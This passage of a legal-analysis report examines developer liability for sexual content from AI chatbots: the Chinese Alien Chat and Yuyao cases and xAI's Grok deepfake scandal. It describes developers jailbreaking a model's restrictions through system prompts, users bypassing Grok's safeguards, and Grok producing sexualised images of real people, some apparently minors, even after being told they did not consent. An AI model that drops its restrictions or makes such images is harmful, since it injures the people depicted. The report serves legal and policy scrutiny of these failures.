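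The developers also had not carried out a security assessment or filed the app with the cybersecurity authorities. According to Cao, the court said that as industry insiders they knew about the 2023 rules. Zhou answered that the app was already running when the government issued the rules in July of that year, and that developing such technology takes time. The developers still had about eight months after the rules took effect before they were arrested. But the developer of a children's homework tutor could have missed the same filing, so the omission is weak evidence that the developers wanted to produce pornography.

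According to Cao, investigators found that the developers had adjusted the system to make sexual conversations run more smoothly, not to improve its performance. This was potentially the most damaging finding, but Cao does not describe what it was based on. If it was based on dated versions of the prompt or on messages between the developers, the finding would be stronger evidence than any single phrase in the prompt. Even without such records, repeated editing suggests that the developers knew how the system was replying, because people who keep revising a prompt usually read the replies to see whether the last revision worked.

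### The developers' explanation

Zhou said that the first developer had never meant to build a pornographic chatbot and had edited the prompt to make the AI "more dynamic and capable of meeting users' emotional companionship needs". That aim could explain a general loosening of the model's restrictions, since a companion that interrupts a love scene to refuse or lecture is a poor companion. It explains less well a line that expressly permits explicit sexual content. The developers could also have intended to provide both companionship and sexual content, if they believed that sex was part of what their customers wanted from a companion.

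Zhou also blamed the underlying models. He told the South China Morning Post that the foreign models available at the time were prone to pornographic replies, and that technical experts had supported this in testimony. If he is right, the prompt may have made less difference than the court believed.

But that argument could hurt the defence on intent. If the developers knew that their model tended to produce pornography, they could foresee that it would do so in their app. They released the app to the public and reviewed only the character descriptions. A Chinese court could treat this as indirect intention, unless the developers had honestly relied on something to contain the tendency.

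Zhou's account of the models and the court's account of the prompt are at least partly compatible. A model might sometimes write explicit replies and sometimes refuse, and a permissive prompt might make refusals rare. The court found that the revisions had led the model to generate obscene content continuously, which is consistent with the model having produced some of it without the revisions.

### Testing what the prompt caused

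Before the appeal, Zhou asked the court to hear AI experts and to have the prompts tested to see whether identical prompts necessarily led to pornographic content. Zhou thought the main issues on appeal were what had caused the obscene replies and how much the developers' changes to the prompt had contributed.

The district court had already ruled on causation. According to Cao, it cited evidence that the model would not have continuously generated obscene content without the repeated changes to the prompt, which means the changes were necessary for the result. Zhou's experiment would have tested whether the prompt was sufficient for it. A prompt can be a cause of obscene content without producing it in every conversation, so Zhou could have shown that many conversations under the Alien Chat prompt remained innocent without contradicting the court.

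An expert could test the court's claim by running real users' messages many times under both the developers' prompt and one that set up the same character without the disputed wording about sex and restrictions. Assessors would count the obscene replies without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Repeating the comparison for each saved version of the developers' prompt would show what each edit had changed.

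The plain prompt is important because a model with no prompt would not be playing a character. If the expert compared the Alien Chat prompt with no prompt, she might attribute an effect of the role-play to the permission. Usama and Chang's measurements suggest that this is a real danger, since persona instructions altered far more of a model's internal activity than "You have no restrictions" did.

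Suppose, using invented numbers, that 29% of replies were obscene under the developers' prompt and 2% under the plain one. The disputed wording would then account for 27 of the 29 percentage points, or about 93% of the obscene replies, and the court's finding would look sound. If the plain prompt produced 25%, the wording would account for only about 14% of them, and the finding would look very weak.

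The experiment would be difficult to do well. Users write each message in response to the last reply, so a message copied from the middle of an explicit chat would lead the model towards sexual replies under any prompt. The expert would have to use opening messages, or ask people to hold new conversations under each prompt without telling them which one they had. She would also need the 2023 version of the model. If its developer had changed or withdrawn it, a newer version might be stricter or looser, and the results could mislead the court in either direction.

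Even a perfect experiment would address only part of the case against the developers. Finding a large effect from the prompt would support the claim that they produced the obscene text, but it would not prove they knew the prompt would work that way. A small effect would weaken the claim that they produced the text, but they could still have added the wording hoping it would work.

### The appeal and the changing charges

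The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court opened the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it. Liu (刘, 2026), in the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, gives the judges' reasons as relayed by defence counsel. The judges thought the technology was complex and wanted to discuss whether authoritative experts should explain it. They also wanted both sides to present and challenge all the evidence before closing arguments. Zhang reports that the court responded positively to the request for expert witnesses but had to consider their authority. MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) also reports that the court was considering whether to appoint recognised experts.

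A second hearing, on 21 May, also ended without a verdict. The reports of the eventual judgment do not say whether any expert testified that day or whether anyone ever ran the experiment.

In a final decision on 3 December 2026, the appeal court upheld the sentences of four years and 18 months but changed the offence from producing obscene material for profit to producing and disseminating it for profit. A defendant's family and Zhou reported the decision, and Zhou described the change of offence as slight. The court had published no reasons by 5 December, so it is unclear whether the judges agreed with the district court about causation, reached their own view or thought they did not need to decide the point.

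The unchanged sentences are also weak evidence, because an appeal court in China generally may not impose a heavier sentence when only the defendants have appealed. In addition, Article 363 of the Criminal Law covers both producing and disseminating obscene material, so the court could add dissemination without imposing a separate sentence for it.

The authorities had disagreed about the right offence from the beginning. Liu lists the changes in the first developer's case:

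| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open an investigation into the app | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain the first developer | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit, and illegal use of information networks |
| Police send the case to prosecutors | Producing obscene material for profit, and illegal use of information networks |
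| Prosecutors file charges | Disseminating obscene material for profit |
| District court convicts | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Appeal court convicts | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit |

The system prompt matters more to a charge of producing obscene material than to a charge of disseminating it. A bookseller can disseminate an obscene novel she did not write, as long as she knows what she is selling. If the Alien Chat developers had only disseminated the chats, the prosecution could have concentrated on what they knew about the replies and how they earned money from them. A production charge requires a link between the developers and the creation of the text, and the prompt is the obvious link. Liu reports that the finding about the prompt was one of the main reasons the district court chose the production offence.

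Dissemination raised a separate problem because each conversation took place between one user and the model. According to Zhang, the district court accepted that the chats lacked the characteristics of dissemination. The appeal court must have disagreed at least in part. It may have thought that delivering obscene text to thousands of customers counts as dissemination even if each customer receives a different text. It also kept the conviction for production, so it presumably still regarded the developers as makers of the content. Without its reasons, nobody can be sure how much weight it gave to the prompt.

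### The Yuyao chatbot

The defendants in Yuyao had left much more evidence of their aims. The fullest account of the prosecution's case is *将AI虚拟恋人异化为批量制黄工具，6人被判刑* (2026), an article posted by the Suibin County procuratorate (绥滨县人民检察院), a public prosecutor's office in north-eastern China. In July 2024 a programmer surnamed Zheng, who had worked on AI at a large games company, noticed that sexual chatbots were popular and profitable abroad. He decided to build one and assembled a team of six. They launched OchatAI_bot on an overseas platform in January 2025 and advertised "unrestricted" interaction with an AI lover.

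The bot sent users' messages to a foreign company's text model. Zheng's team had written prompts to "jailbreak" this model, which means to bypass the restrictions its developer had built in. Users bought points, picked a character such as a flight attendant or an office worker, and chatted. If they ran out of ideas, the bot suggested what might happen next. For more points, it illustrated the scene using an image model the team ran on rented servers, and a later version could turn the pictures into short animations. The team also held contests for sexual character designs, with points as prizes.

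The bot made more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animations but earned only about $24,000. Assessors examined a random sample of 12,500 stills and all the animations. They judged more than 9,000 of the stills (at least 72% of the sample) and more than 5,000 of the animations to be obscene, and some of them showed sexual violence. In Alien Chat, 29% of the sampled chat segments were obscene. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Yuyao users paid separately for each picture and probably asked for one when a scene became explicit.

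On 16 June 2026 the Yuyao court convicted all six of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced them to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, plus fines. None appealed, according to Legal Daily's (法治日报) *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

The judge who handled the case, Zhu Zhanglin, told the newspaper that "producing" obscene material means expressing particular ideas or feelings in it through conception, design or arrangement. Under this definition, a producer need not write the words or draw the pictures. Zhu said that the model had come with safety filters and was not in itself a tool for crime, but that the defendants had made it one by repeatedly rewriting the system prompt and using other technical methods until its restrictions stopped working. Zhu called this "training" the model, as the Shanghai court had in the Alien Chat case, but the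 word is misleading because a prompt does not change a model's weights.

### Whether the developer or the user made the content

Zheng and his colleagues argued that the users were the real makers, since they had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had built. It concluded that the defendants therefore had "substantial control" over what the model produced, and that their conduct had a direct causal link to the obscene images.

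Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, took the opposite view of Alien Chat. Yan told the Beijing News, in comments that the South China Morning Post also reported, that the developers had supplied a tool and had at most helped users generate pornography. Yan therefore questioned punishing the developers when the authorities had not charged the users. The objection relies on a common principle of criminal law that helping someone is a crime only if the person helped has committed a crime. Under that principle, if users commit no offence by writing sexual stories for themselves, the developers cannot be guilty of assisting them.

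The principle is sound, but it may not fit these businesses. Article 363 punishes people who act for profit, and the users were paying customers. Someone who buys an obscene book for private reading doesn't seek a profit either, yet nobody would conclude that the publisher had merely helped an innocent reader. Yan's argument works only if the user resembles an author using a typewriter rather than a customer ordering a book. Users of these apps partly resembled both, because they shaped the story but the model wrote most of it.

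The comparison of users to customers seems closer in the Yuyao case. The team supplied characters with suggestive descriptions, proposed the next turn in the plot when users hesitated, and sold them pictures of the result. Users contributed something too, since they could upload images to create their own characters, but the team had built a feature to encourage each step. The reports on Alien Chat mention no plot suggestions or image generator, so the claim that its developers controlled the content depends more on the system prompt, and therefore on the experiment Zhou wanted.

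"Substantial control" is also a very broad idea, because every app confines its users to a framework that somebody built in advance. The developer whose letter-writing app was told "Nothing is off limits" built one too, but the user who demanded money from his former partner chose the victim, the threat and the sum. It would be strange to say that the developer controlled the letter simply because he used her app. Zheng's team differed from her because they had removed the model's restrictions in order to obtain the kind of material that it then produced. The court's reasoning about control therefore depends partly on its finding about purpose, and a prosecutor who lacks good evidence of purpose should not be able to rely on the framework instead.

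The Shanghai district court cited a regulation to support its conclusion that the developers were producers. Article 9 of the Interim Measures, as quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, makes AI service providers "bear the responsibilities of network information content producers". That is a reasonable way to allocate duties, but it applies to every provider, including one that has done everything possible to prevent obscene replies. It therefore cannot show that a particular provider created a particular text, or intended to. The court had a stronger argument when it said that the developers had played a decisive role in producing the content, because that is a claim about what they did.

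According to Cao, the court also ruled that the software itself was obscene material because it so often generated explicit content. This could make the dispute about users almost irrelevant, since the developers certainly produced the software. But software that can write both innocent and obscene text is not much like an obscene book, whose contents are fixed. Under the court's reasoning, a general-purpose chatbot might become obscene material if enough of its users asked for sexual content.

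Defendants in such cases may also appeal to "technical neutrality", the idea that the supplier of a technology with good and bad uses is not responsible for the bad ones. Zhu rejected this in Yuyao, saying that it did not excuse crime and that developers could be producers even if AI generated the content. Qianlong's (千龙网) *“越狱”AI大模型造黄，研发人员获刑冤不冤？* (2026), a commentary from the Beijing Youth Daily, defended the ruling. It acknowledged that users' choices were the defendants' best argument, but argued that people who jailbreak a model must take responsibility for doing so.

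Zhu and the commentary argued that Zheng's team had turned the original model into something else, so they didn't have to deny that the original was neutral. The US Supreme Court similarly distinguished supplying a tool from promoting its illegal uses in *Grokster*. Neutrality would be a better defence for an app developer who had left the model's restrictions alone and promoted the app for ordinary conversation. The Alien Chat developers' case is less clear, because they publicly promoted companionship while their prompt permitted explicit sex.

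### Proof of intent in the two cases

The reports on Yuyao do not quote the system prompt, and the prosecution hardly needed it to show intent. Zheng got the idea from sexual chatbots, advertised an unrestricted lover and gave prizes for sexual characters. One could infer from this alone that he wanted the bot to produce sexual material, and the prompt showed how the team went about getting it to do so.

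Other evidence showed that the team knew about the legal risk. Zheng had consulted a lawyer and understood that the project was illegal, but he thought the risk was manageable because the bot ran on a foreign platform that people in mainland China could not reach directly. The team replaced a mainland phone number linked to the bot with an unregistered Hong Kong one, and moved sensitive discussions to an encrypted chat service abroad. This concealment makes it difficult to believe that they thought they were running an ordinary companion app, though it would not by itself prove that they wanted to make pornography.

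The defendants also said they had put the bot abroad to avoid harming anyone in China. Prosecutors answered with the team's internal messages, which showed that the developers had noticed users in mainland China were having trouble paying. They could have blocked those users, but they changed the system so that the payments would go through. The messages are unusually good evidence because they record a choice the team made after learning it had users in mainland China, and that choice contradicts what the defendants later told prosecutors.

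The six men did not all have the same state of mind. One worked at a large internet company and left the group for a while after his girlfriend discovered what he was doing and urged him to stop. He said he returned partly to avoid embarrassment and partly because he had heard that an overseas launch carried no risk. Another said he joined out of interest in AI and admiration for Zheng, and hoped to build a community in which people could earn money from characters they created. These motives may affect how much blame each man deserves, but both are consistent with knowing that the bot produced obscene images.

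There is less published evidence against the Alien Chat developers than in the Yuyao case. No report mentions legal advice, concealment, sexual advertising or incriminating messages, and the app was openly available on major platforms. The finding of intent depended much more on the wording of the prompt, the edits and the lack of any check on the conversations. This evidence makes it likely that the developers knew the app was producing explicit sexual content and let it continue. It is weaker proof that they aimed to produce that content, because the companionship explanation could account for some of the same facts. Indirect intention does not require that aim, but a court that did require it would have found the Shanghai case harder to decide than the Yuyao one.

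How much harm the developers did is a separate matter. Zhou asked whether private chats that users had directed themselves had hurt those users at all. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer interviewed by Cao, replied that the platform was public even if each chat was private, and that a lack of safety reviews could damage users' health, especially minors'. The district court found serious social harm and said that the quantity of obscene material, the number of members and the income far exceeded the threshold for a crime. Those figures measure the size of the business better than injury to anyone. Selling sexually explicit fiction to adults is legal in many countries. A reader who thinks it should be legal may accept that the developers intended to provide it and still see little to blame them for.

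Zhu, the Yuyao judge, was also wary of relying on totals. AI can produce thousands of images with little effort, so Zhu thought that courts should make some allowance for inflated quantities when sentencing. Zhu also thought they should distinguish bulk production from replies to individual requests, and public distribution from private conversation. The same caution applies to proof of intent. A total of 370,000 images shows that many people kept generating them, but the contests and the repaired payment system are better evidence that Zheng's team wanted people to do so.

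## Grok and sexualised images of real people

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got the chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women and girls, into sexualised images, often without the subjects' consent. Critics soon pointed to Grok's published instructions, which told it to assume that users meant well. These instructions are weaker evidence of the developer's intent than the Alien Chat prompt, which governed the model that wrote the obscene text, because they were for a chatbot and the pictures came from image tools. The developer's response to complaints is better evidence of its intent than the wording of the instructions.

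That developer is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It trained the model, wrote the system prompts and has owned X since March 2025, so the relevant knowledge is not split between a model developer and an independent app developer. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced in February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. This report uses the older name throughout.

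### How the images spread

An X user could tag @Grok under someone's photograph and write "put her in a bikini", and the bot would publicly post an altered copy. Users could also press X's "edit image" button or upload the photograph to the separate Grok app, which made more explicit pictures and short videos. The launch dates below come from the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a consumer-protection lawsuit against xAI, X and SpaceX in March.

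| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Journalists report that X users are getting Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie |
| 4 August 2025 | xAI launches Grok Imagine, an image generator with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content, and makes it free to everyone about three days later |
| 17 November 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4.1, with more image generation and editing |
| Late December 2025 | "Put her in a bikini" requests spread across X |
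| 31 December 2025 | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January 2026 | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors |
| 3 January 2026 | X threatens to suspend users who make illegal content with Grok and report them to the police |
| 9 January 2026 | X limits the @Grok account's image replies to paying subscribers, but anyone can still use the edit button or the app |
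| 14 January 2026 | X announces that users can no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
| March 2026 | xAI limits Grok Imagine to paying subscribers |

The December images were not the first warning. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, found that people had been making sexually explicit deepfakes with the @grok account since the previous summer. In August 2025 Grok had also produced nude images of the singer Taylor Swift that the user had not asked for, an incident recalled in Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

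The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that 65% of the images, or just over three million, were sexualised (New York Times, 2026). Baltimore's lawyers cite the same research for the period from 29 December to 8 January and add that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. Three million images in 11 days is more than 11,000 an hour. Another researcher, who examined the @Grok account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, put the rate at about 6,700 an hour. Neither figure is limited to non-consensual images, since some users edited pictures of themselves, as Musk did.

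AI Forensics, a non-profit group in Paris, examined 20,000 images from the week after Christmas. According to Fortune (2026), 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, though not all of those pictures were sexual. The group counted 30 that showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

Grok continued to produce sexualised images of real people after the January changes. In mid-January, nine Reuters journalists uploaded photographs of themselves and told Grok that the people shown had not consented or were especially vulnerable. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, Android Headlines reported. Reuters found in early February that Grok was still making them. Sexual deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

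### What Grok's instructions permitted

xAI publishes some of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In January 2026 Belanger, in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, an Ars Technica article, quoted several lines from them and noted that xAI had last updated the safety rules two months earlier, which means around November 2025. The GitHub user pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted a longer copy containing the same lines, last changed on 9 December 2025. The most relevant ones are:

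- "Assume good intent and don't make worst-case assumptions without evidence".
- As an example of that rule, "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage".
- "There are no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes."

The same document bans any help with creating or distributing child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions", where the user clearly intends it. It also gives its rules priority over all other instructions. So the author was not inviting users to sexualise children, and the comment about teenagers is literally true, since some are 18 or 19. The author put a second example next to it, that AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent. Together, the examples suggest that the author was tired of a model refusing innocent requests.

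The prompt bans more than a dozen activities, from phishing to nuclear weapons, but not making sexual images of real adults without their consent. It also includes the instruction "Do not enforce additional content policies." A model that followed the prompt literally would have no rule against undressing a woman in a photograph and could not add one. This omission is more revealing than the sentence about good intent, because the prompt's author had drawn up a detailed list of banned activities, whereas Patsakis and colleagues found that most prompts contain little about harm. According to Baltimore, xAI was meanwhile telling the public that its policies forbade sexualised depictions of real people. So someone at the company had thought about the problem, even if the prompt's author had not.

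xAI could answer that it kept its rules about pictures elsewhere. The copy posted by pre63 introduces the model as Grok 4 and describes a chat assistant on X, Grok's website and their apps. SpaceXAI, as xAI was still calling itself on GitHub, describes the published collection as prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. The description mentions neither Grok Imagine nor the edit button. The copy also names Grok 4 although xAI had released Grok 4.1 three weeks before, so a court could not assume that this text governed the model people were using at New Year.

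xAI publishes a different prompt for app developers who build their own products on its models. It places no restrictions on adult sexual or offensive content unless the app developer adds some. That wording is more permissive, but it governed other companies' apps, not the bot on X.

The chat prompt may still have affected some of the pictures. It includes the line "You can edit images if the user instructs you to do so." When a user asks a chatbot for a picture, the language model typically reads the request, decides whether to call the image tool and writes the description that the tool receives. A permissive instruction could influence each of those steps. However, requests made through an edit button may bypass the chat model and its prompt.

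The published prompts may also differ from the ones xAI was running. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that a sentence blamed for the messages had never appeared in the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. A claimant would need xAI's internal records to be sure which prompt Grok was using on a given day.

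Alex Georges, who runs the AI safety company AetherLab, told Belanger that the rule about "clear intent" meant nothing in practice because he could easily hide his intent. He also said that an innocent request can produce an illegal image. If the training data links girls' swimming lessons to young models in revealing clothes, a request for a swimming-school advertisement might produce one. He therefore recommended checking the finished picture as well as the request. He called the rules "close to the policy I'd write" to look safe while allowing a lot. Georges sells safeguards of this kind and acknowledged that he did not know exactly how xAI's worked. His technical point is still sound, and xAI had conceded part of it in August 2025, when it wrote that "malignant intent" was hard to tell from "mere curiosity".

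Most of what happened on X did not depend on users hiding their intent. A user who writes "put her in a bikini" under a stranger's photograph is open about what he wants, and the picture can humiliate her even if he meant it as a joke. Grok therefore needed a rule about consent, regardless of any assumption about users' motives. The Reuters tests support this, because the journalists told Grok that the subjects did not consent and it usually produced the images anyway. A model that merely gave users the benefit of the doubt should have refused. Either the line about good intent had little to do with the failure, or the requests went to an image tool that lacked an effective rule of its own. An expert could find out which by sending the same photographs and requests through each product, with and without the disputed lines.

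### What the claimants and investigators allege

Claimants have mostly attacked the image features, the missing safeguards and the companies' public promises. Grok's written instructions play little part in the cases as reported.

Baltimore alleges that xAI designed Grok to copy the recognisable features of women and children and present them as subjects of pornography. It argues that a user types a few words and Grok supplies the rest, so the picture reflects choices built into the model more than the user's instructions. The Yuyao court used similar reasoning when it found that the defendants had substantial control over what their bot produced. Zheng's team, however, had removed another company's restrictions to sell sexual images. Baltimore would need evidence of a comparable aim to prove that xAI built a general-purpose product for this use. Its main legal claim, that the companies deceived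 consumers by promising rules that Grok broke, does not require such proof.

Virginia and Oregon brought similar cases on 23 November 2026, the first by US states, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both states accuse the companies of misleading people about their safeguards. Virginia also alleges that the companies intentionally concealed risks. Oregon alleges that they failed to disclose known defects and that releasing Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon.

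To win the penalties for wilful violations under these claims, the states need to show what the companies knew when they made their promises, not that anyone at xAI wanted women to be undressed. Grok's prompt could be useful evidence of that knowledge, since a company that publicly forbids sexualised images of real people but leaves the ban out of its chatbot's list of prohibitions needs to explain the omission. The explanation might be a filter on the image tool, in which case the states would want to know how well the filter worked.

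The people shown in the images have sued too. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She told PBS that Grok confirmed she did not consent and promised to stop, but then produced more explicit pictures. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over sexual images that a Grok user had made of them. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI knowingly allows abusive images and uses them to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the claimant can prove that xAI's staff selected such pictures for training, the company would find it hard to deny knowing what Grok produced.

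In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information and breach of data-protection law, alleging that Grok's design and training enabled it to sexualise her. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that one fake video made by users showed her being drugged with chloroform ahead of a sexual attack. In its written defence, dated 29 October, xAI says it removed the video and other images that broke its rules. It argues that the rest were so obviously fictitious that Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy, and that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

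Asato replied that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add its own graphic details. If that is right, the user wrote only part of the text that produced the picture, and the instructions for the rewriting would be much better evidence of the company's intent than the chat prompt. An instruction to make requests more vivid might be innocent in a tool for illustrators, but one to make them more sexual would be close to directing the model to do what Asato complains of.

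Several public authorities opened investigations in early 2026:

- **France.** Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged abuse of its algorithms and widened the inquiry to include sexual deepfakes. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April. He did not attend, and they said that his absence would not stop the investigation.
- **European Union.** French ministers had suggested that the images breached the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January. Ireland's data-protection regulator opened another in February, partly into whether X had built in data protection and assessed the risks beforehand.
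- **United Kingdom.** Ofcom, the communications regulator, announced an investigation on 12 January. The Information Commissioner's Office followed on 3 February with formal inquiries into how X and xAI had handled personal data.
- **United States.** California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January. Nine days later, 35 attorneys general demanded that it stop the deepfakes. The Washington State Attorney General published their objection that xAI had marketed permissiveness as a selling point and that non-consensual images seemed to be "a feature, not a bug".

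The Irish inquiry may produce especially useful evidence of intent, even though a company can breach data-protection law without intending to. European law requires a company to write an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. If X wrote one for Grok's image editing, it should record which risks the company foresaw. Failing to write one would suggest carelessness but would not prove that anyone had foreseen the images.

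Canada's privacy commissioner had already finished. In June the commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

### xAI's answer and the rulings so far

X's first official response blamed users for prompting Grok to make illegal material and did not apologise for the product, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). An apology in Grok's name that mentioned a "failure in safeguards" also circulated, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked the chatbot to write it. The apology is not an admission by xAI, because no employee wrote or approved it and a chatbot will apologise for almost anything on request.

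xAI has since taken its argument to court. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, contrasts this with the cases in which xAI is the defendant, but the positions are compatible. A user can be fully to blame for a request and the company still at fault for a product that grants it.

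After Virginia and Oregon sued, X's safety team repeated that it prohibits such images and said that users had deliberately bypassed its safeguards. Some users certainly tried, and Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher, told PBS that users are very creative at this and that even a platform acting in good faith struggles to stop them. But X's explanation does not fit the early requests. Fortune found that the simple request "put her in a transparent bikini" still worked on 6 January.

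By 5 December 2026 no reported ruling had decided what xAI knew or intended. In a proposed class action by women in California, a federal judge let the claimants keep their names secret because they reasonably feared retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* covers the latest reported ruling in that case, from around September, in which the judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas. Also in September, xAI failed to block a new Minnesota law against AI "nudify" apps, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

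### How notice changes the reading of an instruction

In law, a person has notice of a fact when someone has told her about it or she has received enough information to find it out. Notice can change what an instruction proves even if its wording stays the same.

Suppose the ghostwriting app goes on sale on 1 March with its usual line, "Nothing is off limits", in the prompt. A user sends a threat on 5 March, the recipient complains to the app developer on 10 March, and the user sends another threat on 15 March. On 5 March the developer may never have thought about threats, in which case she is negligent at most. By 15 March she has read the complaint and left the prompt unchanged, so a prosecutor can argue that she consciously disregarded the risk. If complaints then arrive every day, she can be practically certain that more threats will follow.

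For the argument to hold, a complaint about the same kind of harm must have reached someone who could change the product. St. Clair's exchange with Grok shows why the recipient matters. Telling a chatbot "I do not consent" does not inform the company, but reporting the image does, at least if a person reads the report.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, says she reported images of herself to Grok and X around 2 January, including some that removed her hijab. In a lawsuit filed on 18 November, she alleges that X at first hid the images only from her and left them visible to everyone else, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). If this is true, X's system had registered her complaint. But it may have hidden the images automatically, in which case the episode would not prove that any employee had seen them.

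xAI's knowledge is much easier to establish from early January. The incidents of May and August 2025 had been in the news, but they were scattered, and a company might have believed that it had dealt with them. By 3 January a government had complained and X had itself published a warning about illegal images made with Grok. Six of the 11 days in the three-million estimate fell on or after that date. Anyone at xAI who was following events could by then be practically certain that Grok would produce more sexualised images of people who had not agreed to them.

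Belanger reported during the controversy that xAI still had not changed the safety rules. This counts against xAI, but less than it might seem to, because rewriting the chat prompt might have achieved little if the image tool was at fault. In that case, a sensible engineer would have worked on the tool first. Keeping a permissive instruction after being warned of harm is good evidence of recklessness only if the instruction contributes to the harm (or the developer thinks it does) and the developer has done nothing else to prevent it.

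xAI's changes to the image tools are therefore more important. Six days after threatening users, it limited @Grok's image replies to subscribers. The restriction may have reduced the number of images and made abusers easier to identify, since subscribers leave payment details, but xAI was still supplying the feature to people who paid for it. Five days later it introduced a broader block, which Claims Journal describes as covering revealing images of people "where it's illegal". xAI could evidently restrict the feature by location, so keeping it available elsewhere was a choice. The company may have been right that the law in those places allowed the pictures, but a woman whose photograph a stranger had altered would still have reason to blame xAI.

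An attempted fix is normally evidence against recklessness, because it suggests that the company took the risk seriously. That evidence weakens once the company learns that the fix has failed. Reuters sent X and xAI detailed questions about its findings, but neither company addressed them. After receiving those questions, xAI could not easily claim that it still believed the January block had solved the problem.

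In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was at fault for an earlier injury, because companies might otherwise avoid making such improvements. A woman whose picture Grok altered on 5 January could not use the block of 14 January to prove fault, though she could use it to show that a block had been feasible if xAI denied this. The rule does not bar her from using xAI's complaint records.

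Notice can also make a victim identifiable, which matters under the Restatement's comment on intentional torts. Once a woman has reported that users keep sexualising her photographs, a company that lets them continue knows who will be harmed. Asato's case is in England and does not depend on this test, but she seeks a remedy that fits it, an order that xAI permanently prevent Grok from making manipulated images of her.

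None of this proves that xAI's purpose was to produce non-consensual images. A company can know about a harm and do too little about it, yet still prefer that it did not happen. Evidence of purpose would have to come from elsewhere, such as xAI's promotion of the product, which is how the film studios proved inducement in *Grokster*. Baltimore relies on the picture of Musk in a bikini, to which he replied "Perfect", and the attorneys general rely on the marketing of Grok as permissive. Musk's post is good evidence that he knew about the trend but poor evidence that he wanted Grok to undress strangers, because the picture was of him. On 14 January he wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". He had good reason to draw that line once the scandal had broken, so internal messages from before December would be more persuasive evidence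 for or against such a purpose.

### When tolerating abuse can be a crime in Germany

A team at the University of Passau examined how German criminal law applies to companies when users exploit their models to make child sexual abuse material. Thomas Goger, a senior Bavarian cybercrime prosecutor, took part. The study does not deal with images of adults, so it covers only a small part of what Grok produced.

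The researchers regard users as the main offenders. Those responsible for the AI can be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if they act intentionally. According to the University of Passau's summary of the research, *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*, an operator may commit a crime if it knowingly allows users to create such material and takes no appropriate countermeasures. Brian Valerius, a criminal lawyer on the team, adds that a model that explicitly allows revealing content can be evidence of aiding and abetting. The most extreme cases are models that people on the dark web train specifically to depict abuse.

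Intent is easier to prove under German law than an American lawyer would expect, because it generally includes foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. This is close to indirect intention in Chinese law. Notice of the images shows that the operator foresaw them, and a long failure to act afterwards suggests that it had accepted them.

The researchers also argue that a ban in a company's terms of use does not protect it and may even help to prove intent, since the company must have known of the risk to prohibit it. They are right that a ban does not protect the company, but the claim about intent needs care, because a ban shows awareness but also suggests that the company did not want the result. If awareness were enough to prove intent, a developer that had considered the danger and written a rule against it would be worse off than one that had never thought about it. A ban counts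 against a company mainly when the company knows that people are ignoring it and does not enforce it. The same applies to the line in Grok's prompt that prohibits child sexual abuse material.

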